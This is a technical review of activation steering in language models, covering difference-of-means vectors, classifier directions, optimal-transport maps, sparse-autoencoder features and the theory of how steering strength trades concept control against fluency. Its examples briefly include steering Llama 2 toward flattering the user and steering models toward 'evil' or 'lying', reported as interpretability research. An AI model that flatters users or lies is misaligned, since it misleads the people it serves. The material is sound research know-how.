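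An early experiment shows how much an edit's effect depends on the layers after it. In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) used gradient descent to find a vector that makes the smallest GPT-2 model write a particular sentence. They scored the output with BLEU, which measures overlapping word sequences and reaches 100 for an exact match. A vector added at every token in layer 6 or 7 of 12 scored 100, while the best vector they found for use just before the unembedding matrix scored 6.7.

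Subramani and colleagues suggest that the model has too little capacity above that point. The derivation gives a more specific reason. A vector there is a fixed bias, so it can't favour one word at the first step and a different one at the second unless GPT-2's own logits already supply the difference.

### One pair of prompts

Running gradient descent for every sentence is slow, and each resulting vector represents one sentence rather than a property such as sentiment. Subramani and colleagues computed a sentiment vector by averaging the vectors of 100 positive reviews and subtracting the average for 100 negative ones. When they added 1.5 times this difference to the vector for "the desserts were very bland", GPT-2 wrote "the desserts were very tasty". Subtracting the same amount from the vector for "the taste is excellent!" produced a sentence that kept repeating "bitter".

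Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, dropped the optimisation. Their method, Activation Addition (ActAdd), needs only two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". It pads the shorter prompt with spaces, runs the model on both, and records the residual stream entering a chosen layer at every token position. It then subtracts the second recording from the first and multiplies the result by a coefficient, which gives one vector per position. When the model runs on the user's prompt, ActAdd adds these vectors to the residual stream entering the same layer, at the first few positions.

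Unsteered GPT-2 XL continued "I hate you because" with an insult. After the activations for "Love" minus those for "Hate" were added, it continued "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". Turner and colleagues generated three completions for each demonstration and, in their main set of examples, printed the most compelling one, so these examples show that the method can work but not how often.

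The subtraction removes what the two prompts have in common. The activations for "Love" also reflect traits unrelated to affection, such as being a single capitalized word, and "Hate" shares most of these. In one example, Turner and colleagues used "Love" with only spaces as its opposite, and the completion was still an insult. But they added that vector at layer 10 with a coefficient of 3, and elsewhere they report that the love vector works best at layer 6, so the choice of layer may partly explain the failure. A vector for weddings works well with spaces as its opposite, perhaps because a topic has no natural opposite that shares its other traits.

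Turner and colleagues tested whether ActAdd merely acts like an extra word in the prompt. They took the difference between the embeddings of "Anger" and "Calm", before any layer had processed them, and added it at layer 20. The completion was barely hostile. It was abusive when they instead added the difference between the two words' activations at layer 20. They conclude that most of the vector's effect comes from the processing in the first 20 layers. But vectors have much smaller magnitudes in early layers, so the embedding difference may have failed partly because it was too small.

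Steering with a pair of prompts can't produce every behavior. Turner and colleagues tried to make GPT-2 XL follow the word "goose" with a scream by subtracting the activations for "I can say goose" from those for a prompt that stated the rule. The output was garbled. Adding activations can evidently make a subject or a mood more prominent, but in this case it didn't make the model follow a conditional rule.

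### Averaging over many pairs

With one pair, the difference contains every accidental contrast between the two prompts. Contrastive activation addition (CAA), by Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averages over hundreds of pairs:

$$v=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(p,\,c^+,\,c^-)\in D}\big[a_\ell(p,c^+)-a_\ell(p,c^-)\big]$$

Each prompt $p$ is a question with two possible answers, A and B. The ending $c^+$ is the letter of the answer that shows the wanted behaviour, $c^-$ is the other letter, and $a_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$ at the answer letter. The two runs differ in one token, so most of the question's content cancels. The difference between the letters remains in each pair, but it averages out over many pairs if A is the wanted answer about half the time.

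Panickssery and colleagues tested this on the chat versions of Llama 2, for behaviours such as flattering the user or preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. On the 13B model, adding the vector for immediate rewards raised the average probability of the matching answer from 0.49 to 0.66, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.44. Adding the flattery vector lowered the probability from 0.63 to 0.60 instead of raising it, and subtracting the vector gave 0.56. The vectors also changed free-form answers, although all the pairs used to make them were multiple-choice questions.

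The formula also works without paired questions, because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages. The two sets of texts could be, for example, cheerful and gloomy restaurant reviews. Pairing makes it easier to keep other properties equal. If the cheerful reviews were also longer and less formal, the vector would also reflect those differences in length and formality.

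### Layer, positions and scale

Most studies find that steering vectors work best before or around the middle of the network. ActAdd's wedding vector in GPT-2 XL had an effect from the first layer, which peaked at layer 6 of 48 and then declined. At the peak, more than 90% of completions contained a wedding-related word, compared with about 2% without steering. A vector for conspiracy theories worked better at layer 23, which Turner and colleagues attributed to the concept being more abstract. CAA had its largest effects at about layer 13 of 32 in the smaller Llama 2 model and at layer 14 or 15 of 40 in the larger one.

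Panickssery and colleagues also took vectors from one layer and added them at others. The vector from layer 13 worked even better at some earlier layers, but its effect dropped steeply around layer 17. They attribute this to the model having already used the information by then. The norm of the residual stream also grows from layer to layer, so a vector of fixed length has less influence when it is added later. However, that growth is gradual and seems unlikely to explain such a steep drop.

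The methods also differ in which token positions they change. ActAdd changes only the first few tokens of the prompt, and attention carries the change to later tokens. Changing only early positions can be enough. In Subramani and colleagues' sentence experiment, a vector added only at the first token of layer 6 still scored 99.8. CAA adds its vector at every position after the user's prompt, including the last one, where the model predicts the next word. Turner and colleagues found that vectors added at later positions steered more strongly, but that changing the last position reliably broke the syntax.

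CAA probably avoids this because it adds smaller vectors. At the settings that worked for ActAdd, the "Anger" minus "Calm" vector was nearly ten times as long as the residual stream vectors it was added to. After normalisation, about 90% of the stream at those positions came from the steering vector. The model could still write sentences, perhaps because the rest of the prompt was intact. Panickssery and colleagues point out that adding a vector at every position limits how large it can be before the text gets worse, and they suggest changing fewer positions.

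Steering depends on a vector's direction as well as its length. Turner and colleagues compared the anger vector with random vectors scaled to the same length. The random vectors changed the next-token probabilities more but had little visible effect on what the text was about or how it sounded.

Steering strengths are hard to compare across papers because each method scales its vectors differently. ActAdd multiplies the raw difference between two prompts' activations. CAA gives the vectors for all behaviours the same length within each layer but keeps the differences in length between layers. Other methods first scale every vector to length 1, or measure steering strength in standard deviations of the activations.

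### Classifier directions in attention heads

One can also train a classifier to tell the two kinds of text apart and steer along its weights, instead of subtracting averages. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) compared both methods for getting LLaMA 7B to give more truthful answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. An attention block has several heads, which separately gather information from earlier tokens, and the block adds up their outputs. Li and colleagues trained one linear classifier per head to distinguish true from false answers. Many did no better than chance, but the best was right 83.3% of the time.

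Their method, ITI, changes only the heads with the most accurate classifiers, 48 in the main setting. To each of these heads' outputs it adds $\alpha\sigma\theta$, where $\theta$ is a direction for that head and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along it. This looks quite different from adding a vector to the residual stream, but a fixed matrix $Q$ carries each head's output into the stream. The total change in a layer is therefore

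$$\alpha\sum_{\text{heads}}Q_h\,\sigma_h\,\theta_h$$

which is the same vector for every token. ITI amounts to adding one steering vector in each affected layer. A developer can even store these vectors in the model's bias terms, so that steering takes no extra computation.

The difference of means worked better as $\theta$ than the classifier's weights. It raised the score, which is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones, from 30.5% to 42.3%. The classifier direction raised it to 34.8% and random directions to 31.2%. Li and colleagues tuned the strength separately for each. The difference of means also changed the model's predictions more, increasing cross-entropy on web text from 2.16 to 2.41, compared with 2.21 for the classifier direction. Li and colleagues used the difference of means in all their other experiments, so in practice ITI uses the classifiers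 to choose the heads but not the direction.

The two directions can differ because the best classifier also accounts for variance. Suppose true and false answers differ by 2 on average in one activation and by 1 in another, but the first has a variance of 16 and the second a variance of 1. For normally distributed activations, the best linear classifier divides each difference by the variance, giving weights of 0.125 and 1. It relies almost entirely on the second activation because that one separates true from false answers more reliably. Steering along these weights would change the first activation only an eighth as much as the second, even though the average difference between true and false answers is larger in the first.

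### Changing the spread as well as the average

Adding a fixed vector moves all activations by the same amount. This would turn one set of activations into the other only if the two differed in nothing but their averages. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, measured activations for toxic and non-toxic sentences in Gemma 2 2B and found that their spread differed too. Their method, Linear AcT, therefore gives every individual activation $a$ its own straight-line map:

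$$T(a)=\omega a+\beta$$

The slope and offset come from optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least total movement. For single numbers this has a simple solution: match the smallest source value with the smallest target value, the second smallest with the second smallest, and so on. Linear AcT averages each activation over the tokens of a sentence, sorts the values from both sets of sentences, and fits a line through the matched pairs by least squares. With bars for averages, this gives

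$$\omega=\frac{\sum_i(a_{(i)}-\bar a)(b_{(i)}-\bar b)}{\sum_i(a_{(i)}-\bar a)^2},\qquad \beta=\bar b-\omega\bar a$$

For source values 1, 2 and 3 and target values 4, 6 and 8, the slope is 2 and the offset is 2, so the map reproduces the targets exactly. A difference of means would add 4 to each value and give 5, 6 and 7. (The paper prints the squared target values in the denominator, which looks like a slip. In this example it would give a slope of 0.5 and narrow the spread instead of widening it.)

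The layers need some care, because changing one layer changes the inputs of the next. Linear AcT fits the maps for the first layer, runs the sentences through the model again with those maps in place, and only then fits the second layer. When the aim is to remove a concept, it leaves any activation outside the range of the source sentences unchanged. The strength $\lambda$ sets how far to go from the old value to the new one:

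$$a\leftarrow(1-\lambda)\,a+\lambda\,T(a)$$

A value of 0 means no steering, and a value of 1 applies the full map. ActAdd, CAA and ITI fit the same framework with a slope of 1, and differ only in how they compute the offset and where they apply it.

Rodríguez and colleagues used Linear AcT to make Gemma 2 2B write about each of seven concepts, fitting it on 700 sentences about the concept and 700 about other things. The median probability a judge model gave that the concept was present peaked at 0.87, at a strength of about 1, as the theory predicts. A difference of means needed a strength of about 2.5, and ITI needed about 5 to reach a similar concept score and perplexity. Linear AcT's main benefit here is that its strength needs little tuning. Its slope made almost no difference when reducing toxicity in the same model. Linear AcT cut the share of toxic continuations from 4.17% to 0.56%,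 and the difference of means cut it to 0.54%.

### Features and single neurons

All these methods begin with example texts. Another approach is to look for useful directions that the model already has. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$h\approx b+\sum_i f_i(h)\,d_i$$

Each entry $i$ is called a feature. It has a direction $d_i$ and an activation $f_i(h)$, which is zero for most tokens. If a feature is active mainly on texts about weddings, adding $\alpha d_i$ to the residual stream can steer the generated text towards weddings. The training needs no labels, but someone still has to find the right feature among thousands.

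A single feature often makes a poor steering vector. *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions* (Soo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared four kinds of vector in two Gemma 2 models, using a dictionary of 16,384 features at layer 12. The nine steering targets included anger, praise, weddings and London. GPT-4o mini gave each completion two ratings from 0 to 1, one for how well it matched the target and one for coherence. The table shows the average product of the two ratings.

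| Steering vector | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means (CAA) | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| One feature's direction | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Vector chosen to raise that feature (SAE-TS) | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Vector chosen to raise several features (FGAA) | 0.47 | 0.40 |

The gap between the second and third rows reflects how hard it is to predict what later layers will do. Adding a feature's direction doesn't reliably make that feature more active in the text the model goes on to write, and it changes other features too. SAE-TS therefore fits a linear formula in advance to predict how any steering vector will change all the features, then uses the formula to find a vector that should raise the chosen one. For London on the 2B model, this increased the score from less than 0.01 to 0.56.

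FGAA, Soo and colleagues' method, chooses the features automatically. It subtracts the mean feature activations on unwanted texts from those on wanted texts. It then drops features that are active on more than 1% of tokens and those that are most active on the start-of-text marker. It keeps the remaining features with the largest positive and negative differences and uses the same prediction formula to find a vector.

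FGAA's lead may be somewhat inflated, because Soo and colleagues tuned the number of features it keeps. On the 9B model, the plain difference of means worked best for anger, conspiracy theories and Christian evangelism. *Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary hosted by Stanford University, notes that sparse autoencoders do worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for steering and concept detection.

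Steering with individual neurons requires no extra training. A neuron in a feed-forward block produces one number, and the block multiplies this number by a fixed vector $w$ and adds the result to the residual stream. Changing the neuron's value from $a$ to $a'$ therefore adds $(a'-a)\,w$ to the stream. This is also activation steering, with a direction that comes from the model's weights and a size that depends on the neuron's current value.

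Rodríguez and colleagues describe two earlier methods, Det-zero and AURA. Det-zero sets selected neurons to their average value on texts with the target concept. AURA multiplies a neuron's value by a number below 1, and the better the neuron distinguishes toxic from non-toxic text, the smaller the number. In the toxicity test on Gemma 2 2B, AURA reduced toxic continuations only to 2.12%, while the difference of means removed far more.

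Neurons are often considered hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that explaining a model's computations requires no more neurons than sparse autoencoder features. Neurons are therefore a plausible alternative to a trained dictionary, although explaining a computation is a different task from steering it.

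### The evidence for a sentiment direction

Steering with a single vector assumes that the property being steered corresponds to a direction in activation space. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) tested this for sentiment in GPT-2 and Pythia models, which were small for the time, with at most 2.8 billion weights. They looked for the direction using templated film reviews, which began "I thought this movie was" and continued with an adjective and a verb that were either both positive or both negative.

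They used five methods to find a direction: the difference of means, a classifier's weights, the line between the centres of two clusters (k-means), the direction in which activations vary most (PCA), and distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS uses gradient descent to find the direction along which swapping values between texts changes the model's answer most. In the first layer of the smallest GPT-2, the cosine similarity between any two of the five directions was between 0.73 and 0.99, where 1 means identical. Their similarity to a random direction was at most 0.02. The difference of means and the classifier direction had a similarity of 0.99, so the choice between them hardly matters here, although it mattered a lot for truthfulness.

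The directions also tracked sentiment outside the template. Tigges and colleagues projected tokens from web text onto each direction and took the most extreme 0.1% at either end. GPT-4's positive or negative labels matched the projection for 78 to 89% of these tokens, depending on the method.

That shows only that the direction correlates with sentiment. To test whether the model uses it, they swapped the activations along this one direction between paired texts of opposite sentiment, left everything else unchanged, and checked whether the model's preference between a positive and a negative next word reversed. The table gives the share of reversals in a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, for the best layer in each case.

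| Direction | Template reviews | Real review phrases |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 100% | 53.5% |
| Difference of means | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| Classifier weights | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| k-means | 72.7% | 14.8% |
| PCA | 72.7% | 12.3% |
| Random | 0% | 0.6% |

DAS has an advantage because it optimises for this swap. But it was trained on a few template sentences and still reversed more than half the answers on real reviews. The difference of means, the usual steering vector, had much less effect on real text. Steering could have a larger effect than these swaps, because a swap only moves the activation as far as the other text's value, while a steering vector can push it further.

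Tigges and colleagues found more evidence by removing the direction. They took real reviews that the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model had classified correctly and deleted the activations' components along the DAS directions at every token and layer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 62%, where guessing would give 50%. Removing random directions changed accuracy by less than one point. Removing the sentiment direction only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, nearly half of the total loss, even though commas have no sentiment. The model apparently stores a summary of the preceding phrase there. Adding a vector at every position changes these summaries directly, which adding it only at emotional words would not do.

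They also steered with the direction, but only on one prompt, a glowing film review. As they added larger negative multiples of it in the first layer of the smallest GPT-2, the continuations became steadily more negative and stayed fairly coherent.

Their results on negation show that a word's projection onto the sentiment direction depends on context, whereas a fixed logit bias does not. In "You never fail", the word "fail" starts on the negative side of the direction and ends on the positive side. Across 27 such examples, the projection changed sides between layers 1 and 10 in 78 to 100% of cases, depending on how they had found the direction. Some of the neurons involved are easy to interpret. One in layer 3 is active on "hesitate" after a negation, as in "I would not hesitate", and writes to the residual stream along the sentiment direction. The choice of layer for steering therefore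 matters, because if a positive vector is added at a negated word before these layers, they might reverse it along with the word's own sentiment.

Tigges and colleagues suspected that their single sentiment direction might be an average of several more specific ones. Allowing DAS two or three dimensions reduced reversals on real reviews to 49.0% and 39.4%, but that may be because the extra dimensions fitted the template too closely. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) examines pairs of texts that describe the same event positively and negatively to see whether the difference between them also depends on how the language is used. If it does, a single sentiment vector will suit some texts better than others.

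## What happens as steering gets stronger

Most of the studies above chose the steering strength $\alpha$ by trying several values and keeping the best. Taimeskhanov and colleagues worked out how the output should change as $\alpha$ grows when the steering vector is a difference of means. They solved the problem for a very simple model, then checked whether real models behave the same way.

### A model simple enough to solve

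The simple model stores one vector $h_j$ for each context $c_j$ (the text so far) in its training data and computes the logits as $Wh_j$. It has no layers, attention or normalisation. Training can set these vectors to any values, on the assumption that a large network is flexible enough to produce whatever vectors it needs.

The vocabulary in the data divides into concepts that don't overlap, such as lower-case, upper-case and Greek letters. Each context contains tokens from only one concept, although the next token can come from another. A token $z$ follows every context of its own concept with probability $a_z$ and every other context with a lower probability $b_z$.

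The last assumption is that the model has learned these probabilities perfectly. In a trial run the loss reached 1.3318, close to the minimum of about 1.3317, so the assumption does little harm within the toy setting. The assumptions about concepts are much less realistic, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge. "Cold" can belong to a weather report or a bad restaurant review, and most texts mix several concepts.

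A perfectly trained model's logits equal the log probabilities of the next tokens, plus a constant that the softmax ignores. The steering vector is the difference of means of $h_j$ between a set $P$ of contexts with the target concept and a set $N$ without it. Since $W$ is linear, adding $\alpha v$ changes the logits by $\alpha$ times the same difference in average log probabilities:

$$M(z)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i\in P}\ln p(z\mid c_i)-\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{i\in N}\ln p(z\mid c_i)$$

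$$p_\alpha(z\mid c)=\frac{p(z\mid c)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{z'}p(z'\mid c)\,e^{\alpha M(z')}}$$

Taimeskhanov and colleagues call $M(z)$ the token's log-odds. It equals $\ln(a_z/b_z)$, which is always positive, for tokens of the target concept, and is zero or negative for all other tokens. Steering in this model is therefore logit steering with $M(z)$ as the score, and by the KL argument it is the smallest change that achieves a given average score.

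### Why most probabilities rise and then fall

Differentiating the formula shows how fast each token's probability changes:

$$\frac{d\,p_\alpha(z)}{d\alpha}=p_\alpha(z)\,\big(M(z)-\bar M_\alpha\big)$$

Here $\bar M_\alpha$ is the average score under the steered probabilities. A token gains probability as long as its score is above this average. The average rises with $\alpha$, because its derivative is the variance of the scores, and it eventually exceeds every score except the highest.

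Suppose the Mill Street review can continue with "cold", "good" or "ecstatic", which score −1, 1 and 3. "Good" and "ecstatic" belong to the target concept.

| $\alpha$ | "cold" | "good" | "ecstatic" | Target concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

The probability of "good" peaks at a strength just over 1, then falls as "ecstatic", which has a higher score, becomes more likely. In general, tokens peak in the order of their scores, so every token outside the target concept peaks before any token inside it. Some of those peaks are at negative strengths, so those tokens only become less likely as steering increases from zero. Taimeskhanov and colleagues see a "sweet spot" in this pattern, a range of strengths that favours the concept's words before a few of them dominate.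 The peaks also shift with context, so no single strength is best for every prompt.

The target concept's total probability never falls as the steering strength $\alpha$ increases. Its log-odds rise at a rate equal to the average score of the tokens inside the concept minus the average score of those outside it. If that gap stayed constant, the probability would follow an exact logistic curve. The gap changes somewhat with $\alpha$, so the actual curve is S-shaped but may be stretched in places.

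A concept that contains neither the highest-scoring nor the lowest-scoring tokens disappears under strong steering in either direction. (The explanation under the theorem has it returning to its unsteered probability, but the formula in the theorem sends it to zero.)

### What it costs in cross-entropy

For one context, the increase in cross-entropy is

$$\Delta\mathrm{CE}(\alpha)=\ln\sum_z p(z)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}-\alpha\sum_z p(z)\,M(z)\approx\tfrac12\,\mathrm{Var}(M)\,\alpha^2$$

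The approximation holds for small $\alpha$, and averaging it over contexts gives the theorem. The linear term in $\alpha$ is zero because a perfectly trained model already has the lowest cross-entropy it can reach on its data, so a small step in either direction raises it only slightly.

Take two tokens with a probability of 0.5 each and scores of +1 and −1. The average score is 0 and the variance is 1, so the quadratic rule gives $\alpha^2/2$. The exact increase is

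$$\ln\frac{e^{\alpha}+e^{-\alpha}}{2}=\ln\cosh\alpha$$

At a strength of 0.4, the favoured token has a probability of 0.69. The exact increase in log-perplexity is 0.078, which multiplies perplexity by $\cosh 0.4$, or 1.08. The rule gives an increase of 0.08 and the same factor to two decimals. At a strength of 2, the favoured token has a probability of 0.98. The exact increase is 1.33, which multiplies perplexity by 3.76, while the rule gives an increase of 2 and a factor of 7.39. A model with a perplexity of 10 would go to 10.8 at the lower strength and 37.6 at the higher one.

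Weak steering therefore adds little cross-entropy. Going from a strength of 0.2 to 0.4 nearly quadruples the increase, but it remains small. Beyond a strength of about 1, each further unit of $\alpha$ adds about one unit of cross-entropy. By then the favoured token has little probability left to gain, so the extra strength barely makes it more likely.

### When the prompt stops mattering

In the simple model this increase would go on forever. A real transformer normalises its activations, and that puts a ceiling on the damage. Each block after the steered layer receives a normalised input, so its update has a limited size however large $\alpha$ becomes. The term $\alpha v$ meanwhile grows without limit. By the top of the network it dwarfs everything else in the residual stream, and after the final normalisation only its direction counts. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the logits approach

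$$y(\alpha)\to\text{LN}(v)\,W_U^\top$$

and the same with $-v$ for strong negative steering. The prompt has dropped out of the formula. The model now gives the same next-token probabilities after a restaurant review as after a legal contract, and its cross-entropy on ordinary text levels off because its predictions no longer respond to the text. Their proof covers models that normalise before each block. OLMo 2 normalises each block's output instead, which also limits the size of the updates, so the same limit should apply.

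As steering gets stronger, the next-token distribution approaches the one produced by applying the logit lens to the steering vector itself. This gives a quick way to see what a vector contains. At a strength of 200, the ten most probable tokens for the joy vector included "happiness", "joyful" and "laughter" in some models, and those for the maths vector included "algebra" and "Pythagorean".

### How well eleven real models fit

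The eleven models range from a one-layer network with 9 million weights to Qwen 3 8B, and include GPT-2, Gemma 3, Llama 2 and Mistral. For each of the twelve concepts, Gemma 3 12B wrote 500 texts expressing it. The 500 contrasting texts either expressed the opposite concept or came from the steered model, given an empty prompt. In the main tests, Taimeskhanov and colleagues added the vector at every position of the prompt in a middle layer.

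Cross-entropy fitted best. On all the models, it had a U shape around zero steering strength and levelled off at large strengths. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell as steering towards "evil" got stronger.

The probabilities of individual tokens mostly rose and fell as expected, with a few rising throughout. But each plot follows only eight tokens, which Taimeskhanov and colleagues chose because they were the most probable at a strength of 200. This choice suits finding words tied to the concept, but it tests very little of the claim about most of the vocabulary. The tokens that dominated at large strengths generally didn't have the most extreme log-odds, except when the vector was added at the last layer. The simple model's formula for which token dominates no longer applies when the vector is added at an earlier layer.

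The experiments gave the least support to the S-shaped curve for concept probability. At each strength, the steered model wrote 32 continuations of each of 12 prompts, and Gemma 3 12B judged whether the concept was present. Taimeskhanov and colleagues describe the result as "more often true than false". Steering at early layers gave erratic curves and often promoted unrelated words. Llama 2 was less consistent than the other models, and the curves were messier for the concept of lying than for joy.

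Some curves rose, dipped and rose again. This happened partly because, at certain strengths, a dash or full stop became the most probable token and the output degenerated. Judging errors were another cause. When Gemma 3 1B was steered towards evil, the early rise came from words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge wrongly counted as evil. A stricter judging prompt with examples of near misses removed much of that rise. Even then, an S-shaped curve shows only that the concept's words appear, because the judge's original instructions were to accept any related word, whether or not the sentence made sense.

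They advise finding the strength at which the output visibly degenerates, then searching the smaller range below it for the setting with the most concept presence at an acceptable cross-entropy. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) reports that beyond that range, the steering effect levels off while perplexity and repetition rise sharply.

### Separating preference from utility

A rise in cross-entropy on web text can mean two different things. A model that has merely become more cheerful will predict neutral text worse, and so will a model that has stopped making sense. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, try to measure the two separately. They take a request and two answers to it, matched except that $A_p$ has the target property and $A_n$ has its opposite. For example, both could be readable reviews of the same restaurant, one favourable and one not. They then assume that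 each answer's probability is a product:

$$P(A_p)=P(u)\,P(p_p),\qquad P(A_n)=P(u)\,P(p_n)$$

$P(u)$ is the probability of a valid answer of either kind, and $P(p_p)$ and $P(p_n)$, which sum to one, are the preferences for the two versions. Dividing one equation by the other cancels $P(u)$, and adding them cancels the preferences:

$$\text{preference log-odds}=\ln\frac{P(A_p)}{P(A_n)},\qquad \text{utility log-odds}=\ln\frac{P(A_p)+P(A_n)}{1-P(A_p)-P(A_n)}$$

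Suppose a model gives the favourable review a probability of 0.02 and the unfavourable one 0.06. Its preference log-odds are −1.10 and its utility log-odds −2.44. If steering changes the probabilities to 0.03 and 0.01, preference rises to 1.10 and utility falls to −3.18. The favourable review is now the more likely of the two, but their combined probability has fallen from 0.08 to 0.04.

This definition of utility is narrow because it counts only the two prepared answers. A steered model that writes a different but equally good review is scored as if it had got worse. Xu and colleagues also allow the loss to be averaged per token when the answers differ in length. The two terms are then no longer probabilities of whole answers, so their sum can exceed 1, and when it does, utility is undefined.

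The measurements are still informative because quite different interventions produce the same pattern. Xu and colleagues tested instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B using steering vectors, direct changes to one layer's weights, and LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that learns a compact update to the weights. They scaled each change across a range of strengths. Preference rose roughly linearly near zero strength, then bent and levelled off. Utility peaked near zero and fell on both sides before also levelling off.

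For steering vectors, the limit that Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved is enough to explain the levelling off, because once the next-token probabilities stop changing with $\alpha$, the probabilities of both answers stop changing too.

In some cases, weak steering raised utility slightly. The claim that steering always reduces utility rests on a theorem that assumes perfect training. A real model isn't exactly at a minimum of its training loss, so a small step in some directions can help, at least on some texts.

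### Do steered activations leave the region the model knows?

In the simple model, steering worsens predictions of ordinary text by moving probability towards some tokens, even if nothing inside the network breaks. A pure shift in preference should leave utility log-odds largely unchanged, so their fall needs another explanation.

Xu and colleagues propose one based on geometry. They assume that for inputs the model handles well, the activations at a given layer lie on or near a manifold, which is loosely a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. They also assume that the later layers process an activation less reliably the further it lies from this surface. Steering moves the activation along a straight line, so a large enough push will usually take it off a curved surface. They model the average reliability, or validity, at strength $\alpha$ as

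$$D(\alpha)=\left(1+\frac{(\alpha-\alpha_0)^2}{L}\right)^{-p}$$

where $\alpha_0$ is the point at which the line meets the surface, $L$ sets how far one can go before reliability drops, and $p$ sets how fast it drops. Positive and negative steering each get their own three values. The two log-odds are then

$$\text{preference}=(k\alpha+\beta)\,D(\alpha)+b,\qquad \text{utility}=\beta'\,D(\alpha)+b'$$

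Xu and colleagues include a term $k\alpha$ in preference because the steering vector points towards the target. They leave it out of utility because they assume that the steering direction is unrelated to the direction that represents utility.

In most settings, these curves fit the measurements with an $R^2$ above 0.95 (1 is a perfect fit). But the preference curve has up to nine adjustable parameters, so it could fit smooth data this well even if the account behind it were wrong. Xu and colleagues also inferred $D$ from the same losses it is meant to explain, and never measured how far any activation was from the manifold. For the test set, they refitted the curves instead of using the original fit to predict the new data, and one preference fit there reached only 0.70. The account is compatible with the data, as many others would be.

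Separate values for the two steering directions seem justified. *Steering at the Source* (2026) examined six personas in two models, including Qwen 2.5 7B. Coherence broke down at lower strengths, and more steeply, when steering brought out an extreme persona than when it pushed the model towards neutral answers. Perplexity didn't fully reflect this difference.

Moving steered activations back toward natural ones provides better evidence that the distance between them does harm. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) trains a diffusion model, which learns to turn noisy data into realistic data, on a language model's ordinary activations. The method then treats the steered activation as noisy data and cleans it up before the next layer receives it. On a base Llama model with 8 billion weights, this improved the trade-off between concept and fluency scores compared with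 steering with sparse autoencoder features alone.

*Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) reports a similar result for an architecture with a built-in filter. Its later layers keep only the strongest of a set of learned features, so they can discard whatever a steering vector adds that doesn't fit. The model's peak concept score was about 0.23, compared with about 0.18 for an ordinary transformer, and its fluency fell more slowly as steering got stronger. This is weaker evidence than the diffusion result because the two models also differ in ways unrelated to how they treat steered activations.

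### No prompt produces the same activations

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) uses "non-surjective" to mean that no prompt produces the steered activations. It proves that if the steering vector is a difference of means built from at least two texts on each side, the probability that a steered activation exactly equals one that some other prompt produces is zero. Someone could choose a vector to force a match at one token, but the activations would then differ at the next.

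The proof uses the fact that activations in common transformers are analytic (very smooth) functions of the weights, and so is the squared distance between a steered activation and another prompt's activation. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights that random initialisation has probability zero of landing in. Mishra and colleagues construct weights for which the distance isn't zero, so it can't be zero everywhere. An earlier result implies that the distance still has probability zero of vanishing after a finite amount of training.

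They also searched for matching prompts in three small models with at most about a billion weights, using ten prompts for each of two steering vectors. Their algorithm tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeps the one whose activation matches, and moves on to the next position. It recovered the original prompts from unsteered activations but failed at the first token every time when the activations were steered. Even at high steering strengths, the nearest candidates usually spelled out the original prompt, which produced unsteered text. The search covers only prompts of the original length, so the general claim depends on the theorem.

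Mishra and colleagues' result tells us less about text quality than it seems to. Prompts are countable, so the activations they can produce are isolated points in a continuous space with thousands of dimensions. Almost any change to an activation misses all of these points, even one far too small to affect a single word. Xu and colleagues' manifold includes the neighbourhood of natural activations, and their account depends on how far outside it an activation goes. Mishra and colleagues do not establish how close steered activations can come to natural ones, but they do show that adding a vector is not equivalent to rewording the prompt.

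### Do better methods improve the trade-off?

Any method can make the text more fluent by steering less. To improve the trade-off, a method must give better text at the same level of control, or more control at the same quality.

SPLIT, the method that Xu and colleagues derive from their analysis, trains the steering vector instead of taking a difference of means. With $\mathcal L_p$ and $\mathcal L_n$ for the cross-entropy losses on the two answers, it minimises

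$$\lambda_p\mathcal L_p+\lambda_n\mathcal L_n+\gamma\,\max\big(0,\;\theta-(\mathcal L_n-\mathcal L_p)\big)$$

The first two terms protect utility by keeping both answers probable, including the unwanted one. The last term raises the preference log-odds until they reach a margin $\theta$. Together, the terms train a direction to change the preference between the answers without making both improbable.

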